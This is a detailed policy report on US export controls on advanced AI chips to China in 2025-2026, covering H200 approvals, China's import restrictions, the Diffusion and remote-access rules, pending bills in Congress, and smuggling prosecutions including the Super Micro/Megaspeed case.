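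AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31 percent of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called the share "astonishing" and asked whether Commerce had done a serious security review. However, Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that some buyers were added to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences. The January rule bars military users as BIS defines them and does not refer to the Pentagon's list. The approvals therefore don't show that BIS broke its own conditions, but they do show that those conditions allow sales to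 companies that the Pentagon considers part of China's military effort.

The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* lends some weight to McGuire's question. It reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals. The Commerce Department answers the criticism by saying that the January rule added significant security requirements.

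Far fewer chips had reached China than BIS had approved. The released entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 in recent weeks. By November, several large internet companies each had about that many, and around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong, according to people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

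The estimate of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on October 25. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, that is about 80,000 H200s, while 600,000 would be worth $18 billion. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the stockpile as sales to China, or the estimate, which comes from two unnamed people, may be too high. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China, so chips stored there need a licence too. Mainland data centres probably held tens of thousands of H200s under licence.

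### Why Beijing held the chips back

The Chinese government was responsible for much of this gap, and its resistance began with the H20. In July 2025, soon after the US government agreed to allow H20 sales again, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". The remark recalled the opium trade that Britain forced on China in the nineteenth century. Phenomenal World writes that it angered Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy the H20. China's internet regulator also summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, which Nvidia denied. In September, the regulator told companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips.

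China treated the H200 similarly. In January 2026, in the same week as the BIS rule, Chinese customs officials told import agents that the chip was not permitted to enter the country, Reuters reported. The government later relaxed the ban and began considering imports case by case under its own licensing system. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that companies must keep most of their US-licensed chips outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that many of those chips would have to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

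An H200 needs permission from two governments, and each has its own quota. Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek in July that they could have limited numbers of H200s for training models, AsiaOne reported, citing The Information. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. The officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference. This division makes sense for a government that wants its own chip industry to grow, because it admits foreign chips for the work that domestic ones do worst and reserves the rest of the market for Chinese suppliers.

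Chinese companies would have bought more H200s. By the end of October a server with eight of them cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that complies with the export rules. At list price, those orders were worth over $35 billion, far more than Nvidia has earned from the H200 in China.

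### Dependence or supply

Supporters of the sales argue that they could keep Chinese companies tied to American technology, because developers who write their programs for Nvidia's chips and software find it hard to switch. Sales could also deprive Chinese chipmakers of customers, and the revenue pays for Nvidia's research. Kessler said that H200 sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". But security experts and former officials from Trump's first administration called the return of the H20 "a strategic misstep" in a letter to Lutnick, arguing that the chips would help a military and economic rival to build better AI.

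Much of the disagreement depends on whether an imported chip replaces a Chinese one or adds to the supply. If Chinese factories could supply the whole market, an H200 sold to Tencent would take an order from a Chinese chipmaker, and the dependence argument would have some force. If the factories already sell all they can make, the H200 gives China extra computing power without taking orders from its chipmakers. Server prices have tripled, which suggests a shortage and supports the critics.

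Beijing's conduct also weakens the dependence argument. A company may stay with Nvidia out of habit, but a government that sees dependence as a threat can order it to buy elsewhere. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) cites a headline reporting that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, who had been among the leading advocates of exporting American technology. Beijing's import limits have also kept the critics' fears from being realised so far, since a few tens of thousands of H200s add little to China's computing power. If Beijing admitted all the chips that BIS approved, and nearly all of them were H200s, China would gain the equivalent of about 390,000 B200s in TPP.

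### Chips, rare earths and the summits

China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and weapons, and it restricts their export much as the United States restricts chips. It began requiring export licences for several of them in April 2025, the month the United States blocked sales of the H20. When the United States reversed that block in July, Lutnick linked the decision to an agreement on magnets. China announced much broader rare-earth controls in October. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of that month, China suspended the new controls for a year. The United States suspended a rule that had extended its Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies. Trump's decision on the H200 came within six weeks of the meeting.

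The two governments published no agreement exchanging H200s for rare earths, so the evidence for that link is mainly timing. Lutnick openly linked the H20 to rare earths. When a government trades away a control, the other side learns that the security reasons for it are negotiable and gains a motive to create new pressure. The trade also works only if the other side wants what is offered, and Beijing has lowered the value of the H200 concession by restricting imports of the chip.

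Trump and Xi met three more times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen on November 19. They extended the trade truce to January 10, 2027 and agreed to communicate better about AI risks, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The US still tightened its rules on Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026). The meeting produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Ng reports that Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December.

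By then the H200 trade had largely halted. Colette Kress, who became Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang resigned in November, told investors on November 17 that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had left those sales out of its forecast. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. The January rule remains in force, so BIS can still approve sales.

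Congress may soon gain the power to review and block licences for advanced chips, much as it can block major arms sales. The AI OVERWATCH Act would grant this power in the form that Mast introduced in the House in December 2025. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported in July that Senator Jim Banks, a sponsor of the GAIN AI Act, had put the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defence bill for 2027. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), the House added the act to its own defence bill in December 2026, along with two other bills on chips and chipmaking machines, and Bloomberg reported on December 8 that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days.

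## Third countries and rented computing power

A Chinese company can use advanced AI chips without possessing them, through what is called remote access. Suppose a data-centre owner in Malaysia buys Nvidia servers and rents them out. Engineers in Beijing log in over the internet, upload their program and training data, and let the chips run for weeks. Then they download the finished model's weights and run the model in China. The chips stay in Malaysia, so a control on shipping them to China doesn't apply.

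Chinese companies turned early to renting chips they could not import. The speech-recognition company iFlytek, which has been on the Entity List since 2019, rented access to A100s through third parties, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal described four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives holding 80 terabytes of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 Nvidia servers there, or about 2,400 chips if each server held eight. By November 2026 the newspaper was describing giant Malaysian data centres as a key source of computing power for China's leading AI companies. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, comments that most of this was a system the US government had chosen. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control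 Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips.

### The 2009 opinion on cloud computing

The legal basis for these rentals was a January 2009 letter from BIS. A company had asked in October 2008 how the EAR applied to "grid" and "cloud" computing, in which customers stored data or ran programs on someone else's machines. BIS (2009) answered that the service was not subject to the EAR, because the regulations cover commodities, software and technology, and a provider that sells only computing capacity sends its customer none of these. BIS (2014) restated this position in an opinion on cloud software.

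That reasoning fits the wording of the regulations, but it came before anyone trained large AI models on rented chips. BIS controls the H100 because of the calculations it can do, and a renter benefits from those calculations as much as an owner does.

In May 2025 BIS warned that providers of rented computing power might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer was training a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Few customers would disclose such a purpose, and the controls did not cover ordinary commercial training.

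### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to deal with third countries through the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule required a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security for advanced AI chips sent anywhere in the world, with exceptions and quotas that determined how many each country and company could have. It came closer than any other American rule to allocating computing power worldwide. It also introduced a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models.

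The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The first tier was the United States and eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom. Companies based in these countries could import chips for use there without a quota. The third tier was China, Russia and the other countries under US arms embargoes, together with Macau, and it faced a presumption of denial. All other countries, including Poland, Switzerland, India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, were in the second tier, where the quotas applied.

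BIS wrote the quotas in TPP, so they would have bought fewer chips as the chips became faster. Dividing by the H100's TPP of 15,824 gives the number of H100s:

| Allowance in a second-tier country | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer's small orders in a year, with no licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| All ordinary licensed buyers in one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One approved local company in one country, by the end of 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

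Small orders didn't count towards the national cap, and a government could have doubled its cap by signing a security agreement with Washington. The much larger allowance in the bottom row was for companies that BIS had approved in advance, after checking their security and ties to China.

Cloud companies from the first tier could get a different permission covering their operations worldwide. They had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in first-tier countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any single country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company like Microsoft with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have placed up to 250,000 in the second tier, with at most 70,000 in Malaysia.

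These limits would have restricted remote access indirectly. A cap on the number of chips in Malaysia would also have limited how many its data centres could rent to Chinese companies, whatever the 2009 opinion allowed. For some sales within the first tier, BIS also required the buyer to certify that it would not transfer the chips outside those countries. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, notes that this promise also covered renting them out as cloud infrastructure. For orders above 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first shipment.

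### Objections and withdrawal

Nvidia called the rule "misguided" within hours of its announcement. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that second-tier countries would worry about their future supply of American chips and turn to Chinese companies. Allies objected to the tiers. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the first tier, although goods are supposed to move freely among all of them, and the European Commission complained publicly. Poland, which hosts American troops, was in the same tier as countries with close ties to Beijing.

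The caps were generous for most countries, few of which had close to 50,000 advanced chips, but they would have seriously hindered the handful that wanted to become centres of AI computing. Washington later considered allowing the United Arab Emirates 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, ten times what the rule would have allowed the country's ordinary buyers over three years. The rule's supporters saw this limit as its main advantage, because a government that wanted more chips would have had to offer security guarantees in return.

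Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it said would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-class. BIS promised a replacement but issued none for eighteen months, and the unenforced rule stayed in the regulations.

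This caused a problem because the Diffusion Rule had rewritten older provisions that BIS still wanted to apply, including the licence requirement for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) explains that BIS restated this requirement in its guidance of May 31, 2026 to end the uncertainty. A Chinese company therefore needed a licence to own the chips in Malaysia, but it could still rent them from someone else.

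### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS addressed rented computing power on November 19, 2026, in the same rule that formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". Because of an executive order, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence" wherever earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", but it covers the same chips.

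The rule regulates remote access indirectly. BIS still controls the movement of the chip, and now requires a licence if the chip is going to a data centre that will provide a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company. This is an end-use control, the same kind of rule that BIS applies to goods bound for a missile programme. Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, therefore finds that the 2009 position survives in a narrower form. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) incorrectly describes the rule as treating remote access as an export.

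A data centre needs a licence if it provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to such customers. About 760 H100s or 333 of the newer Blackwell B200s reach this threshold. Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72, so five racks would exceed it.

**Linked data centres.** BIS adds together data centres that are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, so an operator can't stay under the limit merely by dividing the chips among several buildings. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. It expects the way BIS combines sites to be one of the main subjects of public comment.

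The test is whether the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of the more than twenty countries under US arms embargoes, including China, which BIS lists as Country Group D:5. A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba therefore counts as Chinese, but a Singaporean company with an office in Shanghai does not. The test applies wherever the data centre is, in Japan or Norway as well as in Malaysia.

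The exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" of the intended use at the time of the transaction. Under the EAR, knowledge includes being aware that this use is highly probable, and BIS may infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoids finding out. BIS also expects data centres and exporters to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

A data centre operator may take on a Chinese tenant years after its chips arrived. BIS can still apply the control because the EAR define a transfer within a country to include a change in an item's end use, even if the item does not move. The data centre's owner or operator must then get the licence, whether or not it took part in the original sale.

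A manufacturer also cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign-made server. The EAR usually exempt foreign products with only a small share of controlled American content, but BIS has removed that exemption in this case.

BIS reviews the applications case by case, without a presumption of denial. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products a shop displays or which videos a social network plays next, because it considers them less dangerous. The exemption matters to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which use many chips for this purpose. It will also be hard to police, because the same servers could be used to train a language model.

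Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". For a company that must replace its chips every few years, losing access to Nvidia's next generation could cost more than losing a tenant. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect must arrive by December 21, 2026.

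### Licences for five more countries

The second part of the rule depends on where the chips are going, regardless of who will use them. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers these countries to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, which means that someone moves the chips to a place or user the declared sale did not cover. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The rule also restored older licence requirements for countries in three of BIS's groups of concern, which include much of the Middle East and Central Asia.

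American companies and their subsidiaries don't need a licence to receive chips in the five countries, as long as the exporter reports the transactions. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft can therefore expand in Johor without applying for a licence, but a Malaysian competitor needs BIS's permission for each purchase. The exclusion has a security rationale, because American courts and regulators have authority over an American parent company. It also gives American cloud companies a considerable commercial advantage.

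Unlike the Diffusion Rule, the new rule sets no national quotas, so a country's limit depends on individual licence decisions and is not known in advance. BIS warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under the export rules.

### A data centre in Johor

A hypothetical example shows how the two parts work together. An operator in Johor orders 2,000 H100s after the rule takes effect, planning to rent some to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company and the rest to Malaysian banks. The subsidiary wants either 500 chips, with a combined TPP of 7.9 million, or 800, with 12.7 million.

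| Case | Licence because of the destination? | Licence because of the Chinese customer? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian operator rents out 500 chips | Yes | No |
| Malaysian operator rents out 800 chips | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysian operator rents out 500 in Johor and 300 at a linked site in Thailand | Yes | Yes |
| American operator in Johor rents out 800 chips | No, if the exporter reports | Yes |
| Japanese operator in Osaka rents out 800 chips | No | Yes |
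| Malaysian operator rents out 800 chips, only for recommending videos | Yes | No |

Suppose the Malaysian operator gets its import licence and initially rents 500 chips to the Chinese tenant. A year later, the tenant asks for 300 more. The operator now needs a second licence, even though no chips would move, because renting out 800 would cross the threshold. If it had already been renting out all 800 before November 19, it would have to obtain a licence by February to continue.

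This case is simple because there is only one Chinese tenant. Three unrelated Chinese tenants with 300 chips each would together use 14.2 million TPP, although none would cross the threshold alone. BIS's introduction refers to access for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies", so a cautious operator would count all three together.

### Affiliates of listed companies

A separate BIS rule covers companies owned by those on its Entity List. A listing used to apply only to the company named, so a listed manufacturer could keep buying through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies. If two listed companies held 30 and 20 percent of a venture in Thailand, the venture would also face restrictions.

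The affiliates rule was in force for six weeks before BIS (2025) suspended it on November 10, 2025 as part of the truce with China. The suspension ends on November 9, 2026, and the rule then takes effect again unless BIS grants an extension. The extension of the wider truce into January 2027 makes this likely, but the truce doesn't change the regulations by itself.

The suspension of the affiliates rule had a limited effect on advanced AI chips, because a Chinese company's subsidiary already needs a licence for them wherever it is, whether or not its parent is on the Entity List. The rule matters mainly for less advanced goods, such as ordinary servers and chipmaking parts, and for ventures in which listed companies hold half the shares but no Chinese company is the ultimate parent.

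### Objections to the new rule

BIS published the 132-page rule for inspection on November 16 and put it into effect three days later. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the usual duty to consult first (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies may comment until January 19, 2027, but they must comply in the meantime. The act also shields export rules from most ordinary court review, so a company challenging this one would have to argue that BIS had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

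The rule's origin was also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the National Security Council and the Treasury had ordered the rule and supplied its text. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The rule came days after Nvidia's Jensen Huang resigned over his links to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing chips to China.

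Morrison Foerster also objects that the rule makes "significant but contestable" claims about the legal status of data centres that already served Chinese companies. Operators had relied on the 2009 opinion for years when they signed contracts with those companies. If BIS now concluded that some of the contracts had been unlawful, the operators could face penalties for conduct they had good reason to think was allowed.

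### First effects on cloud contracts

Some suppliers imposed limits much stricter than BIS's threshold. According to two people who spoke to CNBC, within a week some sellers of Nvidia chips had told neoclouds, the smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, that they would supply nothing if any of the capacity was for Chinese companies (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). Nvidia's earlier policy was to refuse customers that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese firms. A total ban is a sensible precaution for a seller that can't monitor how its customers use the chips and may be held responsible for what it should have known.

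The effects soon reached lenders and manufacturers. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, cites reports that Nvidia asked the companies that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. It also cites reports that Dell and Supermicro told customers there they could not deliver existing orders, and that banks paused loans for related projects. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counted a combined $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule. Some of the delayed business may resume once BIS starts granting licences.

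Some operators have tried to sell their chips instead. Thousands of Nvidia's B300s, a faster version of the B200, came onto the market, many of them meant for data centres serving Chinese firms. Asian data centres also began seeking American customers. The price of renting a B300 fell about 7 percent in the month to November 26, but only the last week of that month came after the rule, so the rule cannot explain the whole fall. The Chinese government has threatened countermeasures.

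### What Chinese companies can still rent

A tenant that stays below the threshold can still train a capable model. DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours. The H800 does AI arithmetic as fast as the H100, so 758 H100s, just under the limit, could do the same work in about five months. The developers of today's leading models use far more computing power than that, but the threshold still allows tenants to train smaller models, run experiments and adapt models whose weights are free to download.

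A Chinese company could also rent from many unconnected data centres. Ten sites with 700 H100s each would give it 7,000 chips, nine times the threshold, without any one site exceeding it. This would work poorly for training a single large model, because the chips would have to exchange results constantly between buildings, and connecting the sites closely enough for that would probably make them "linked". It would work much better for inference, since each site can hold its own copy of the model and serve its own users. Even then, the company would have to be careful, because sending each question to the least busy site is arguably balancing workloads.

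SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move toward training models inside China and running inference abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That would fit Beijing's import policy, which reserves the H200s it allows in for training. It would also make the supply of chips inside China more important than it was when a developer could rent a large cluster in Johor.

Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may also still lawfully build data centres in the United States itself and use them from abroad. An end-use control on exports does not cover a chip that an American factory or importer sells to an American data centre, because the chip never leaves the country.

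### Remote-access bills in Congress

Congress has been working on the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control rentals of computing power directly. The bill would add remote access to the Export Control Reform Act, which now covers exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. BIS could then require licences for remote access and punish violations (Crowell & Moring, *House passes Remote Access Security Act to limit adversaries remote access*, 2026). The power would apply only after a finding that an item's use might seriously endanger American security or foreign policy (Baker McKenzie, *US House passes Remote Access Security Act*).

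Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, brought the bill to the House floor on January 12, 2026, under a procedure that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). It passed by 369 votes to 22. A month earlier, Senator Dave McCormick's office had announced a Senate version with a Republican and a Democratic sponsor (*Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins reported that the House bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee. In December 2026, Nanos and colleagues still listed it as upcoming legislation.

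A data-centre owner could use the bill to challenge the November rule, arguing that BIS would not need a new law to regulate remote access if it already had the power to do so. BIS has a good answer for new shipments, because it has long attached conditions to how buyers use exported goods. Its position is weaker for chips that were already abroad, where the only change is that the owner rents them to a different customer. The new law would settle the question, and according to Latham & Watkins it would also cover remote access to items inside the United States.

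How much the Remote Access Security Act would cover depends on its drafting. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill but considers the Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure services too narrow and recommends expanding it. The American Action Forum's *AI export controls balancing national security and AI innovation* accepts that such limits would probably hinder foreign adversaries, but expects them to slow AI development in the United States as well.

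## Enforcement and smuggling

These rules depend on someone noticing when a company breaks them. Breaking them is lucrative because Nvidia servers sell at high prices on China's unofficial market. To supply that market, a smuggler has to mislead the manufacturer, the reseller or BIS about who will receive the chips.

### How BIS finds and punishes violations

The companies that make and sell the chips do most of the checking. They must check their customers against the Entity List and look for warning signs, such as a new company ordering thousands of servers or a buyer refusing the usual installation service. If they ignore such signs, BIS can conclude that they knew of the violation. They also file an electronic declaration for most large shipments, listing the goods, value, buyer and destination. Officials compare these declarations with other countries' trade figures and with banks' reports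 of suspicious payments, and they receive tips from competitors and employees. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers.

BIS can send an officer to carry out an end-use check. Before a shipment, the officer tries to establish that the buyer exists and has a plausible need for the goods. After a shipment, the officer looks for the goods, but even a successful check only establishes what was in the building that day. BIS needs the host government's cooperation, and in China the commerce ministry has to agree to each visit. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes trade with the buyer harder. After another 60 days, BIS can move the buyer to the Entity List.

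BIS can impose a civil penalty without proving that a company meant to break the law. It can fine the company up to about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and can also cut it off from American goods. The hard-drive maker Seagate agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million for supplying Huawei. The Justice Department can bring criminal charges, which carry up to 20 years in prison, but it has to prove that the defendant acted wilfully. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed in 2025 to plead guilty over sales to a Chinese military university and to pay about $140 million. Such penalties matter much more to companies with a business to protect in the United States than to a trading company that can close and reopen under another name.

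### BIS's budget and staff

Congress gave BIS about $191 million a year for fiscal years 2023 to 2025 and about $235 million for 2026, a smaller increase than the administration had requested. The bureau had fewer than 600 employees in 2024, including its licensing staff, and about a dozen export control officers abroad. One of them, in Singapore, covered most of Southeast Asia as well as Australia. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in 2025 that he wanted more enforcement agents and more officers overseas.

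BIS enforcement staff cover everything subject to the EAR, from aircraft parts to chemicals, and since 2022 the controls on Russia have taken up much of their time. The servers in a single alleged smuggling scheme, described below, were worth more than ten times the bureau's annual budget. BIS gets help from the FBI, the customs service and Homeland Security's investigators, so its budget understates the resources behind a major case. But few of those agencies' staff can tell a controlled server from an ordinary one, and none of the agencies routinely inspects data centres in Malaysia.

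### The prosecutions

The Justice Department brought its first large group of AI chip cases in 2025. The table lists the main ones and two from 2026, with each case's status at the time of the announcement.

| Announced | Where | What prosecutors alleged | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | California | Two people sent tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips, including H100s, to China, partly through Singapore and Malaysia | Both charged |
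| November 2025 | Florida | Four people sent 400 A100s to China and tried to send ten H100 computers and 50 H200s | All four charged |
| December 2025 | Texas | A network exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s | One man and his company had pleaded guilty; two others charged |
| March 2026 | California supplier | Three people sought millions of dollars' worth of chips for shipment to China through Thailand | All three charged |
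| October 2026 | California | The owner of a technology company helped to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers | Arrested |

The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes the March case, and Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* describes the October one. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) lists companies that looked legitimate, transit points in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods as recurring features of the alleged schemes.

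The Texas case became public on December 8, 2025, the same day President Trump announced he would allow sales of the H200 to China. Shipping the chip there without a licence remained a crime, but prosecutors were describing it as a danger to national security while the White House was setting terms for selling it.

Other governments can prosecute only under their own laws, not US export rules. Singapore therefore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 for allegedly lying to suppliers about where servers worth about $390 million would end up. In August 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents to hide illegal exports of AI servers to China. They include a senior manager at Nvidia and two employees of the server maker Super Micro, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

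### Super Micro and Megaspeed

The largest American case also involves Super Micro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. On March 19, 2026, prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. Agents arrested Liaw and Sun that day but could not find Chang, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

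Prosecutors allege that three men sold servers to a company in Southeast Asia that passed them on to customers in China. An FBI official quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *3 Men Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle U.S. AI to China* (2026) said the defendants used fabricated documents and set out bogus equipment for auditors to count. The "dummy" servers allegedly took the place of real ones that had already left for China.

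The $2.5 billion usually cited for the case is the value of the servers sold to the Southeast Asian company. A narrower allegation in March was that the company repackaged $510 million worth of servers and sent them to China. At an assumed $300,000 per eight-chip server, $510 million would buy about 1,700 servers, or 13,600 chips, and $2.5 billion would buy about 67,000 chips. The larger figure better reflects the size of the alleged scheme than the number of chips known to be in China.

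Sun pleaded guilty in October, and Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Super Micro, which is not a defendant, said in March that it was cooperating with the government and that the defendants' conduct went against its policies.

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one. They charged Shuwei Shao, a Chinese executive, and for the first time connected the case to Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shao used his own companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China. Shao and Chang are fugitives, and Liaw is awaiting trial. Each faces three conspiracy charges, for violating export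 controls, smuggling and defrauding the government. *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Shao's charges carry a combined maximum of 30 years in prison.

Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) summarises new allegations that describe in unusual detail how a company's own controls can fail. The server maker stopped doing business with Megaspeed around late February 2025, pending a compliance review. Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the company's checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company, and wrote in a text message that the real buyer was Megaspeed. In July 2025, a month after Nvidia had also cut Megaspeed off, Liaw allegedly urged Shao to order 256 more.

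If the account is accurate, the compliance department identified the right customer, but a senior executive bypassed it. Better lists of suspicious companies would not have helped, because the order was under a different name.

Megaspeed, which is not a defendant, has said that it is conducting an internal inquiry and runs a "legitimate and lawful business". Nvidia says it is cooperating with the government, and prosecutors do not accuse it or Jensen Huang of taking part. Shao is believed to be in China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, so Liaw's trial may be the only one in which a court tests these allegations.

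### How Washington handled the Megaspeed inquiry

Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, more than two years before these charges. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports the timeline that the Commerce and Justice Departments gave in November. Commerce asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected a site in Singapore with local police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Singapore's police confirmed in October 2025 that they were conducting their own inquiry.

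The senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Foreign Affairs committees suspect that this account is incomplete. They asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether Nvidia had contacted the investigators, and whether anyone had halted the Commerce inquiry or moved it to the Justice Department. They gave him until December 1 to answer. A transfer is normal when a civil inquiry turns up possible crimes. The December indictment makes it harder to argue that officials suppressed the case, though they could still have delayed it.

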